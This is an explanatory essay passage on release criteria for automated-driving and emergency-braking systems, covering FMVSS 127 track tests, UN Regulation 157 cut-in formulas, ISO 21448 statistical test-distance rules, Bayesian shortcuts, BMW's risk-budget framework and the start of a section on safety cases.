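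Sakurai points out that coverage is a relative measure, while the failure rate is absolute. Suppose a circuit develops 100 faults in a billion hours and its monitor misses one of them. Coverage is 99% and the rate of missed faults is 10⁻⁹ per hour, so the circuit meets both targets. If a cheaper circuit develops 2,000 faults in a billion hours with the same 99% coverage, its monitor misses 20, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is twice the limit.

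These targets work because engineers can estimate the failure rate of a type of chip from large numbers of identical parts. But a pedestrian detector can miss a pedestrian even when its hardware works correctly, and it will miss the same pedestrian every time it is given the same image. The failure rates of its chips therefore give no information about these misses.

For software, ISO 26262 has tables of methods instead of failure rates. Each table rates techniques as highly recommended, recommended or neither for every ASIL. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces the table on error handling. Graceful degradation, which means giving up less important functions to protect the essential ones, is highly recommended at ASIL C and D. Running independent versions of the software in parallel is highly recommended only at D.

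An auditor can check such a table line by line, but some lines mean little for a neural network. One is structural code coverage, which measures how much of the program the tests have executed. A conventional program has many branches, and a test cannot reveal an error in a branch it never enters. A typical network puts every image through the same sequence of multiplications, so a single image can bring code coverage close to 100%. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of testing methods for machine learning in cars, concludes that certain ISO 26262 process requirements cannot apply to learned software.

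ISO 26262 also leaves room for judgement, even in the parts that look strictest. Developers may replace a listed method with another if they give a rationale. For hardware, the chipmaker Infineon describes two alternative ways to show that the residual risk is "sufficiently low", and only one of them uses the overall failure rate. Standards vary in how prescriptive they are, and ISO 26262 is somewhere in the middle.

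### Automatic emergency braking in the United States

American law pushes regulators much further towards fixed tests. By statute, every federal vehicle safety standard must be achievable in practice, address a real safety need and be "stated in objective terms", as NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* explains. That rule, issued in 2024, created Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically when a collision with a vehicle or pedestrian is imminent.

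In the simplest test, the car approaches a stationary dummy vehicle at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h and must stop without contact, with nobody touching the brake. If the tester brakes moderately, the test speed can reach 100 km/h. In other tests, the vehicle ahead is moving at 20 km/h, or brakes suddenly when it is 12 to 40 m in front. The pedestrian tests use mannequins.

| Pedestrian mannequin | Speed of the car | Light |
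|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Daylight and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Daylight |
| Child coming out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult standing in the lane, facing away | 10–55 km/h | Daylight and dark |
| Adult walking ahead of the car at 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Daylight and dark |

The regulation also specifies the test conditions in detail. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the federal regulation as published online by eCFR, requires a dry track and an air temperature between 0 and 40 °C, without rain or fog. Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux, and darkness tests allow at most 0.2 lux. The soft cover of the dummy vehicle may flutter by no more than 10 mm. Such details matter in a pass/fail rule. The carmaker FCA, for example, complained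 to NHTSA that wrinkles and flutter in the cover made it unclear what counted as a collision.

Two further tests check that the car does not brake unnecessarily. In one, it drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two parked vehicles 4.5 m apart. The system must not add 0.25 g or more to any braking the driver applies in either test.

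NHTSA rejected several softer versions. Many suppliers and carmakers wanted a car to pass if it succeeded in five runs out of seven, as in the agency's consumer rating programme, but NHTSA required it to succeed every time the agency tests it. A car that avoids the mannequin nine times in ten, with each run independent, has a 97% chance of succeeding in at least five runs out of seven, but only a 48% chance of succeeding in all seven. It would pass a single run 90% of the time. The chance of catching a mediocre car therefore depends on how many runs the agency carries out, even though the pass mark is fixed.

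The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, wanted the rule to allow some contact with the mannequin when the car starts at more than 30 km/h, as long as the impact is no faster than 25 km/h. It estimated that the risk of serious injury would remain well below 10%. NHTSA answered that hitting a person is not acceptable at any speed. Testing cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how much harm to tolerate. But NHTSA, a public agency, made the choice after receiving more than 1,000 comments and published its reasons.

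NHTSA asked whether carmakers could keep records showing that they had followed the lifecycle standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, instead of taking the two false-braking tests. FCA objected that the agency needs to know that a product performs well enough, not how its maker developed it. Volkswagen and the supplier ZF preferred the records. NHTSA kept the tests, though it thought that following process standards in good faith probably makes cars safer.

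Large manufacturers must comply with FMVSS 127 from 1 September 2029. The Alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to 1 September 2031, but the proposal is not yet final. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA reports that model year 2025 cars still have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

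The agency had been more optimistic in 2024. It tested six models from 2023, and one of them avoided contact at least once in every lead-vehicle condition. Succeeding once in each condition is much easier than succeeding every time, so the later results are not very surprising. The dispute also shows that a fixed threshold lets everyone see that current cars fall short and makes the regulator defend a delay openly.

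### Putting numbers on a careful driver

Emergency braking is a narrow function, whereas an automated driving system has to do everything a driver does. The UN's 2026 rules for such systems contain mostly general requirements. One, Sidley reports, is that the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to driving. The rules also compare the system with a competent and careful human driver.

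Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA in February that this comparison is a sound starting point but is not enough. Manufacturers would need objective criteria to certify their cars, and the agency would need them to check the certificates. In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported and 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles. Consumer Reports also welcomed safety cases, provided that somebody independent reviews them.

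An older UN rule shows that regulators can put numbers on the careful driver, at least for one task. Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane without supervision, at first only up to 60 km/h and later up to 130 km/h. One of its main scenarios is the cut-in, in which a slower vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. As adopted in 2020, the regulation requires the car to avoid a collision if the cut-in leaves enough time:

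TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

TTC, the time to collision, is the gap between the vehicles divided by v, the difference between their speeds. It is measured when the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The first term on the right is the time allowed for braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 s allows for the delay before the brakes take full effect. If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other vehicle at 30 km/h, v is 8.3 m/s, so the limit is about 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 m. If the gap is 10 m and the cars collide, the system has failed. If it is 7 m, the regulation does not require the system to be able to avoid the collision. The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

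The regulation's guidance also contains a model of a competent driver, which separates avoidable cut-in collisions from unavoidable ones. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, then 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g. Consumer Reports' request is therefore practicable for cut-ins. It is much harder to meet when a driver would slow down because children are playing near the road, since a reaction time cannot describe that decision. Approval under Regulation 157 also doesn't rely on the tests alone, because the approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety documentation.

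China intends to supplement the UN framework with fixed tests. Wang's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) reports that China's mandatory national standard for automated driving will set clearer safety baselines for each level of automation and introduce standardised test scenarios. The drafters had finished by 26 June 2026, and the standard was going through approval. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) adds that the standard's more detailed requirements will cover levels 3 and 4. How clear a stopping point this gives Chinese manufacturers will depend on whether the scenarios come with fixed pass marks.

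### What a pass leaves open

The most common objection to fixed tests is that companies will build for the test. NHTSA accepts that they do. In its experience with consumer ratings, "manufacturers design systems to meet whatever thresholds are set". The agency argues from this for stricter thresholds, and its 2020 tests give the argument some support. At the time, existing programmes tested vehicles against a stopped car at speeds up to only 40 km/h. Of the 11 vehicles NHTSA tested, only three could avoid a stopped car at speeds up to 72 km/h.

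But designing to the test also makes a pass weaker evidence of how a car will behave in other situations. A detector trained on thousands of pictures of the official mannequins would recognise them very well but might still miss a person in a wheelchair. The Automotive Safety Council, a suppliers' group, made a similar point about false braking, saying that a carmaker could program a car to pass any specific test.

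The tests in Standard 127 also leave out common crash conditions. The lead-vehicle tests take place only in daylight, but according to NHTSA about 49% of fatal rear-end crashes happen at other times. About 28% happen when the weather is not clear, and no test takes place in rain or fog. The standard requires braking to operate up to 145 km/h when a vehicle is ahead, but includes no collision test above 100 km/h.

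A subtler problem is that the tests are unbalanced. Standard 127 lists 20 combinations of scenario, braking and lighting in which the car must brake, but only two scenarios in which it must not, and neither contains anything shaped like a person. A developer can therefore lower the pedestrian detector's confidence threshold to improve the car's chances in the braking tests, with little risk of failing the other two. On the road, the car may then brake for a shadow when a lorry is close behind.

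Honda warned that systems would have to brake with "significantly reduced recognition reliability" to avoid contact at higher speeds. NHTSA replied that well-designed systems should not have this problem, and that makers whose cars brake needlessly too often could face action over a safety defect. But its November 2026 proposal asks for data on unexpected braking, so the agency seems less certain than it was.

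Real-world evidence for the technology is encouraging, but there is much less evidence for the tests. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, estimates that automatic braking halves front-to-rear crashes and that the pedestrian version prevents 25 to 27% of pedestrian crashes. NHTSA cites both figures. The cars in those estimates did not have to meet anything like Standard 127, so a large benefit is possible even with undemanding tests.

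Both estimates compare cars that have the system with cars that lack it. To find out whether test results predict safety, researchers would have to compare the crash rates of cars that scored well and cars that scored badly, and NHTSA's rule contains no such comparison. Research by the IIHS in 2022 suggests caution about untested conditions. It found no reduction in pedestrian crashes on unlit roads at night, and the institute's pedestrian test had until then taken place only in daylight.

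### Less predictable tests and regular revision

Making fixed tests less predictable can partly answer this objection. Standard 127 already lets NHTSA choose any speed within a range, so a maker cannot tune the car for 40 km/h and ignore 43. Under Regulation 157, the organisation that carries out the tests for the approval authority chooses the exact parameters. These rules protect well against tuning to a single number, but the tests still use the same mannequins and a dry track.

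Regulators could go further by keeping test scenarios secret. An approval authority in Europe or Japan could put a wheelchair user on the track without warning the manufacturer. This would be difficult in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars and need to know what the tests require. The practical compromise is to publish the range of possible scenarios but keep the selection secret. The tests' effectiveness then depends on how wide a range the rule makers thought of.

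Another answer is to treat the tests as a minimum. NHTSA describes its false-braking tests as "by no means comprehensive" and expects manufacturers to do more. Consumer Reports likewise argues that submitting a safety case should not excuse a company from any federal standard. This is the most defensible form of the position, since a car that hits a mannequin in good light on a dry road is not ready. But passing the tests does not establish that a car is ready, so the team still has no stopping point. NHTSA leaves each manufacturer to decide how far its cars should exceed the minimum, and notes that the answer varies with how much risk the company is willing to accept.

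Rules also go out of date. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment*, issued in December 2025, concerns a review of 81 federal standards that the agency wrote on the assumption that a human would be driving. In the notice, the agency admits that it sometimes cannot foresee new technology. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that in 2026 NHTSA proposed to exempt vehicles without manual controls from the requirements for windscreen wipers and defrosters. NHTSA also proposed to drop the requirement for a brake pedal or hand brake in vehicles that no human will ever drive. Those vehicles would still have to stop within the usual distance, but NHTSA treats whether they brake at the right moment as separate from that standard.

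Regularly revising a test can help. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (IIHS, 2026) describes how undemanding the institute's original braking test was. A car could get an advanced rating by slowing by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph. In 2024 the institute replaced it with a faster test that adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets, and manufacturers improved their systems in response.

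A private institute can change its test whenever it likes, while a regulator has to consult, publish, answer petitions and allow time for redesign. NHTSA began its research on pedestrian braking in 2011, issued the rule in 2024, and may not enforce it until 2031. The Federal Register's amending notice of the same title (2024) shows that, within seven months of publication, the agency had to correct the test in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. A bill before Congress would make the agency review all its standards every four years. That would be a considerable improvement, but a manufacturer can retrain a pedestrian detector and send it to cars already on the road several times a year.

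## The case for a statistical release target

Passing a test on the track is little evidence of how often a car will hurt people on the road. Advocates of a statistical release target want developers to estimate that frequency directly. Developers set a tolerable rate of harm, such as one injury per 100 million km, and a level of confidence, such as 95%. They then collect driving data until they can claim that the car stays below that rate with that level of confidence.

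A statistical release target suits machine learning because it allows some misses but limits how often they occur. Unwanted braking also counts toward the limit, whether or not an engineer foresaw its cause. Civil aviation already sets such targets, requiring that a catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

ISO 21448 includes a stopping rule of this kind in Annex C, but the annex is only guidance. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), Putze, Westhofen and colleagues found no requirement to quantify risk in the standard's clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test planning, so a team may evaluate every risk qualitatively. This matters in Germany because, they note, the rules on autonomous driving there accept compliance with ISO 21448 as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

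### The stopping rule in Annex C

The annex uses the example of an emergency braking system that brakes when nothing is there. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Technical University of Darmstadt, reconstructs the reasoning. It starts from the benchmark that unwanted braking may be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. If, to use invented figures, a country's drivers cover 600 billion km a year and have 600,000 such collisions, the tolerable rate, A, is one unwanted braking per million km. The formula takes the benchmark as given, but whether it is the right one is a social question.

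Next, the team assumes that unwanted brakings happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate. The number of them in a given distance then follows the Poisson distribution. If the true rate is r per km, the probability of exactly k events in d km is

P(k) = e^(−rd) × (rd)^k / k!

For no events at all, this reduces to e^(−rd). A car whose true rate is right at the limit could therefore be lucky and finish the test without an event, with probability e^(−Ad). The team decides how large a chance of this it will tolerate. Statisticians call that chance the significance level, α, and the confidence is 1 − α. Setting e^(−Ad) equal to α and solving for the distance gives the rule in the annex:

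d = −ln(α) / A

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, so the car must drive 3.0 million km without any unwanted braking. A team may instead plan from the start to allow one event. It then needs the distance d at which a car with an unwanted-braking rate exactly at the limit A has a 5% chance of at most one event. Solving e^(−Ad) × (1 + Ad) = 0.05 gives 4.7 million km.

The longer test has an advantage for a good car, as the chances of passing show.

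| True rate of unwanted braking | 3.0 million km, none allowed | 4.7 million km, one allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per million km (at the limit) | 5% | 5% |
| 1 per 2 million km | 22% | 31% |
| 1 per 10 million km | 74% | 92% |

A car whose true rate is half the limit fails the shorter test almost four times in five. Developers who want a fair chance of passing need either a car whose true rate is several times lower than the one they declared or a much longer test.

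Teams can also lower the confidence level. ISO's example uses 67%, which cuts the test distance to 1.1 million km but gives a car at the limit a one-in-three chance of passing. Going from 67% to 99% makes the test about four times as long. Because teams choose the level themselves, they could shorten a test by almost two-thirds by choosing 67% instead of 95%. Betschinske and colleagues found no publication that recommends this and warn that others may see it as negligence.

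### Why a failed test cannot simply go on

The team has to fix the number of permitted events before the test begins. Suppose the car brakes for nothing after 2 million km of a test that allowed no events. If the team keeps driving to 4.7 million km and applies the rule for one event, the car gets a second chance to pass. A car at the limit has a 5% chance of passing at 3.0 million km, and a further 2.6% chance of failing there but passing at 4.7 million. If the team would also accept two events in 6.3 million km, the total rises to about 9.4%, and it would be wrong to report 95% confidence.

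If the event was serious, the engineers change the car and start again from zero. Even then, if their changes make no difference, a car at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time and is more likely than not to pass at least once in 14 attempts. Anyone who judges the result therefore needs to know how many tests came before it.

A method that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945 lets testers look at the data as they go. They choose two event rates, one just unacceptable and one comfortably good, and keep comparing how well each explains the data. For example, the rates might be one event per million km and one per 2 million km, with a 5% risk of passing a car at the worse rate and a 10% risk of failing a car at the better one. The car then passes after 5.8 million km without an event, and each event adds 1.4 million km to that distance. It fails early if, for instance, it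 has four events in the first million km.

This sequential test saves driving mainly when events occur, because the team doesn't have to start again after each one. It rarely shortens a run with no events. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, such a run would be shorter than under the simple rule only if the team accepted at least about a 92% chance of failing a car that achieves the better rate.

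### Deaths and 275 million miles

Deaths are far rarer than unwanted brakings, so the same formula gives a far longer distance. Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning in *Driving to Safety*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. Their best-known result, as reported in the engineering magazine article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, is that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without causing a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The human rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

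A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. That distance would establish only that the car is no worse than human drivers. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, no developer had logged much more than 1.3 million autonomous miles. To estimate the car's death rate to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

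Safety engineers still argue about the result. In one discussion, Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, asked why anyone would use only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in about five months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. Strigini (2025), replying under the same title, defended the original argument as a straightforward application of classical statistics to a system that does not change and whose use stays the same.

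Jones is right that the waiting time depends on the size of the fleet. But a fleet of 100,000 would be customers' cars, and their data would arrive after the decision to sell them. This may be acceptable for a supervised level 2 system, because the driver limits the harm while the data come in. But the manufacturer would have to release a level 3 system before knowing whether it was safe.

Standards writers seem to have accepted that road driving cannot provide all the evidence of safety. A draft of ISO/TS 5083 suggested that a level 3 system needs about as much real-world test driving as a current level 2 system. If the tolerable rate is much lower at level 3, driving the same distance can't show that the system meets it, so other evidence is needed as well.

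### Counting events that happen more often

The required distance is inversely proportional to the tolerable rate, so teams save most by counting something more common than the harm itself. Annex C does this with conditional probabilities. Most unwanted brakings injure nobody, so the tolerable rate of the behaviour is higher than the tolerable rate of harm:

R = A / (P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(injury))

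Suppose society accepts one injury per 100 million km from unwanted braking. Demonstrating that rate directly at 95% confidence would take 300 million km of driving. Suppose also that another vehicle is close behind in one out of five cases of unwanted braking, that its driver fails to stop in one out of ten of those, and that half of the resulting collisions cause an injury. One unwanted braking event in 100 then causes an injury, so the car may brake unnecessarily once per million km, and demonstrating that rate would take 3 million km. These figures are invented, and a team using the method would need real ones.

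Putze and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) find three faults in how the annex handles this step. One is that its probabilities leave out the effect of earlier events in the chain. The chance of injury, for example, depends on how hard the car braked as well as on whether the driver behind lost control. Another is that its method allows for only one behaviour leading to the harm. If three behaviours can each cause the same injury and each reaches the full allowance, the total may be three times what society accepts.

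The annex's third fault is to assume that field data on traffic can supply the probabilities, which also depend on the system. A car that drives itself only in traffic jams has a vehicle close behind almost all the time while it does so. In the invented example, this would raise exposure from one in five to nearly one, and the required distance from 3.0 million to about 15 million km.

DLR's correction is to add up every known route to the harm:

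P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B given T) × P(E given B and T) × P(H given E, B and T)

Here T is a triggering condition, B the hazardous behaviour, E the resulting hazardous event and H the harm. In their example, a lorry carries plates of ice on its roof. The car may follow too closely because it does not recognise the danger, or it may swerve into a neighbouring vehicle when the ice falls. Both routes can end with the ice hitting the car, so both belong in the sum. The bound holds only if the list of routes is complete, so it does not cover scenarios that nobody has thought of.

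The formula requires several kinds of data. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023) rates proving grounds and simulation as suitable for measuring how often a car misbehaves once the trigger is present. Traffic data are better for measuring how often other vehicles are then in a dangerous position. None of these three sources provides the probability of the trigger itself.

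Teams can also count precursors of the hazardous behaviour. An emergency braking system predicts collisions, and only some of its false predictions make the car brake. Suppose a team has observed 299 false predictions, none of which led to braking. It can claim with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of false predictions lead to braking. If the limit is one unwanted braking per million km, the system may then make one false prediction per 10,000 km. The team can demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence by driving 30,000 km without a false prediction. The confidence in the combined result is at least 90%, because each of the two claims has a risk of up to 5% of being wrong.

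However, at one false prediction per 10,000 km, the team would have to drive about 3 million km to collect the 299 it started with, which would eliminate the saving. The team benefits only if it can get those predictions elsewhere, such as from recordings made with an older car. Betschinske and colleagues, who have worked on this method, say the team must then show that the old recordings produce the same distribution of false predictions as the new car's sensors would. They know of no established way to correct for a difference.

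Extreme value analysis infers the rate of collisions from near misses. Engineers record, for example, the smallest time to collision in each encounter, fit a distribution to the most extreme values and extend the curve to zero. The Darmstadt review reports that Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson obtained collision rates consistent with traffic statistics from much less driving than the simple rule needs, but their results varied with the measure of closeness they chose. The method also relies on collisions being more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible for a car that tends to brake slightly late, but a detector that suddenly fails to see a pedestrian may cause a collision without any near misses beforehand.

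### Starting from what engineers already know

The simple rule assumes no prior knowledge of the car. Developers usually know a good deal about their car before it reaches the road, and Bayesian statistics lets them use that knowledge. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution of belief over possible accident rates, and updates it with the test data.

A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, gives exactly the rule in Annex C. Another common choice, Jeffreys' prior, puts more weight on rates near zero, which reduces the 3.0 million km to 1.9 million without any new evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted method for deriving a better one from expert knowledge or data from earlier cars.

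Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, propose a more careful method called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method uses the most pessimistic prior that agrees with them. Suppose they are 90% sure, from the design and earlier tests, that the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The pessimistic assumption is that in the remaining 10% of cases the car is only just worse than human drivers, because that is hardest to detect. After n miles without a death, their confidence that the car is at least as safe as people is

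0.9 × e^(−εn) / (0.9 × e^(−εn) + 0.1 × e^(−pn))

where p is the human rate and ε a hundredth of it. It reaches 95% after about 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million. Most of that confidence was there before the car had driven a mile, so anyone who doubts the initial 90% has little reason to accept the final 95%.

The method also requires much more driving than the alternatives when deaths occur. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares ways of supporting a claim of 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles after 43 deaths. Under the prior beliefs in that example, conservative inference requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as classical testing or standard priors. The extra miles are needed to rule out optimism that an analyst may have built into a standard prior without noticing.

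### Simulation and the verdict on shortcuts

Simulation might replace road testing altogether. Carmakers commonly record sensor data on test drives and replay them through each new version of the software, so they don't have to repeat the drives. But a new camera, or the same camera in a different position, would have recorded different images. The supplier ZF announced in 2021 that it could convert old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published details.

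Developers can also test individual scenarios in simulation or on a proving ground. For these tests to replace road driving, developers would have to show that the scenarios cover at least as much as road driving would. The Darmstadt review found several measures of coverage, but no publication that defines how much is enough. Engineers also test selected values, such as pedestrian distances of 20 and 30 m, and assume that the car behaves similarly in between, which is not always true.

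Some teams choose difficult routes so that problems show up sooner. To turn the results into a rate for ordinary driving, they would need to know how much more common each difficulty was on the test route than elsewhere. The reviewers found nobody who had done this for road tests of a complete car.

The reviewers conclude that all of these shortcuts have substantial shortcomings and that none can fully replace driving on real roads. They acknowledge that their ratings of the methods are subjective. The supplier Continental funded the work and took part in it. A supplier would benefit from shorter tests, so its involvement gives little reason to distrust a conclusion that road tests remain necessary. The reviewers still think that methods can be combined, as BMW did for its first level 3 car.

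### BMW's framework, step by step

Werling and colleagues break the risk down into parts small enough to measure, then recombine them in a simulation. They illustrate this with a system like BMW's own. They warn that they gave up some realism for clarity, especially in the numbers, so none of the rates below describes the car BMW sells.

The work begins with a limit for the whole vehicle. The system must cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do at each of three levels of severity, with an added safety factor. In the example, manual driving leads to 140 severe and 10 fatal injuries per billion hours, so the limit for severe or fatal injuries is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour before any safety factor.

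Engineers then list the scenarios in which the car could do harm and estimate the risk of each:

injuries per hour = scenarios per hour × P(wrong behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

They can respond in three ways, depending on the result. They accept the risk of a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead, because this is so rare that it would add only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour, or 0.4% of the limit, even if the car never reacted. They remove automatic lane changes, which would need a lower failure rate than the planned sensors seem able to achieve. For the remaining scenarios, they write a safety requirement.

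One such scenario is a partly blocked lane. The vehicle ahead steers around another that has stopped between two lanes, and the automated car will hit the stopped vehicle unless it brakes. This happens once every 50 hours, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the engineers allow this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the car must fail to react in no more than 5 in 10 million cases. Showing this by testing the complete car would take about 2 million successful trials, which is far too many for a test track.

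BMW's answer is redundancy. A camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) each check for the obstacle, and the car brakes if at least two detect it. One faulty sensor therefore cannot prevent necessary braking or trigger false braking.

Suppose the team records 1,000 representative encounters, and the three sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. It estimates each miss probability as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), which avoids treating a sensor with no misses as perfect. This gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail together is

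p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The team would need about 100,000 successful stops, 100 times as many encounters, to reach the same estimate by testing the car as a whole. Even so, 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is 22 times the probability allowed for the blocked lane. To reach that target, three equally good sensors would each need about 2,450 encounters without a miss. These estimates are averages over the plausible values, not limits that hold with 95% confidence. A sensor that misses an average of three obstacles in 1,000 has a 5% chance of missing none in the test.

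A sensor can also detect an obstacle too late, so the engineers study what affects the detection distance. In one example, they vary the other vehicle's angle and position, their own car's speed and the rain. They miss the effect of the angle when they change one factor at a time over 100 trials, but find it with 96 trials that cover every combination of high and low values. They also find that the angle matters more at some speeds than at others. They use data from customers' cars to work out how often each condition occurs, and link everything in a network of conditional probabilities.

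A computer then draws 100,000 random versions of the blocked-lane scenario from this network and calculates whether the car stops, how fast it hits the obstacle if it doesn't, and how likely an injury is. This scenario alone results in 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, more than seven times the limit for the whole car.

Simultaneous misses by two sensors could explain at most a fifth of that risk, judging by the sensor estimates above. Most of the risk comes from braking too late at higher speeds, which a count of missed obstacles would not have revealed. The engineers reject shortening the delay before the sensors report an obstacle, because it would cause more false braking, and lowering the top speed, because it would make the system unavailable too often.

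The engineers use the fleet data to find a better solution. Vehicles stick out into the lane because traffic in the next lane is congested, so the engineers limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. They set the limit so that the total risk stays within the budget, although the paper gives neither the limit nor the new estimate. As this redesign shows, a numerical target can add to a pass/fail test by showing engineers which scenario needs work and how much improvement they need.

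### The completion rule

The framework also has an explicit stopping rule. The process is complete when the models include "all relevant evidence" and the simulations show that the risk over all scenarios meets the limit. Few other proposals for automated driving define a stopping point this clearly. Werling and colleagues report that estimated risk usually falls during development but sometimes rises when real data replace an early assumption. The evidence requirement is important because a team that stopped as soon as the estimate met the limit could miss such a correction. Somebody must still judge which evidence is relevant, because simulation cannot determine that.

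The limit is easier to check, but the precision of the estimate can be misleading. BMW's simulated risk has a margin of error of about 19% either way, which covers only the randomness of drawing 100,000 samples. With 100 times as many samples, the margin would shrink to about 2%, even if the model were badly wrong.

The estimate also leaves out programming errors. Werling and colleagues say there is no broadly accepted way to measure software reliability statistically, so they rely on the development methods in ISO 26262 to make such errors rare enough. They report that the cars on the road are operating within expected norms, but publish no figures to compare with the prediction.

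### How much depends on the assumptions

The two-out-of-three calculation depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 defeats two sensors at once, perhaps because radar and lidar both confuse a stationary vehicle with the background. The true probability of failure is then at least 10⁻⁴, more than nine times the estimate. A test with 1,000 encounters has only about a 10% chance of including such a case. BMW trains the three sensors' networks on separate data and models the common causes its engineers know about. Rain, for instance, reduces both the sensors' detection range and the grip available for braking. But a cause that nobody has identified will not be in the model, and the test is too small to reliably reveal it.

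Road tests have a similar weakness, because a distance target specifies how far to drive but not where. Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2022), in *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets*, object that such targets contain no minimum requirements for the scenarios a car must encounter. Suppose a car brakes for no reason once per 10,000 km in snow and never otherwise. If snow makes up 2% of its customers' driving, the car brakes needlessly twice per million km overall, double the limit in the earlier example. A test fleet in a warm region would complete its 3.0 million km without an event, and the formula would give 95% confidence that the car meets a limit it actually exceeds.

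Madala and colleagues make the same complaint about the benchmark. A national crash average mixes all kinds of roads and drivers, while an automated car may operate only on motorways in good weather, where people also crash less. A car could beat the national average and still be more dangerous than the drivers it replaces.

The formula assumes a constant accident rate, but it still works for the average when rates differ between night and day, provided the test contains both in the right proportions. Changes over time are harder to deal with. Sensors age, and Werling and colleagues point out that automated cars may themselves alter the traffic around them, in which case the test conditions would no longer quite match those on the road.

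A statistical release target assumes that the car stays the same, which is the assumption most at odds with normal practice for learned systems. Developers change the software during testing to fix problems the tests reveal. Zhao and colleagues studied 51 months of Waymo's road tests using models designed for software that changes during testing. BMW reduces the problem by recording its track experiments, so that engineers can run new software on the old data without repeating the drives. Neither the Poisson formula nor a simulated risk can show how much of the earlier evidence still counts after retraining.

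A release target therefore needs reasons as well as data, and Werling and colleagues treat their release documents as a safety case.

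## The case for a safety case judged by independent assessors

No test programme or accident rate can cover everything that happens on public roads. Advocates of the safety case therefore ask the developer to state what it believes about the car, set out the evidence and explain why that evidence is enough. Competent outsiders then try to refute this argument. The car is ready for release when they have failed, or when the remaining doubts are small enough for someone to accept openly.

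Track tests and statistical targets still count as evidence in such a case, but the developer also has to show how they relate to driving on real roads. For instance, if a test fleet has completed its target distance, an assessor would ask where it drove, and the developer would need a good answer before release.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case begins with a broad claim, such as that the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians within its operational design domain. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer divides it into narrower claims. The strategy is the reason the narrower claims together establish the broader one. Evidence, such as a test report, supports the narrowest claims. Assumptions are statements the developer takes to be true without proof.

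A defeater is a reason the argument might fail even though the evidence is genuine. For example, a test report may be accurate even though the pictures in the test came from a different camera.

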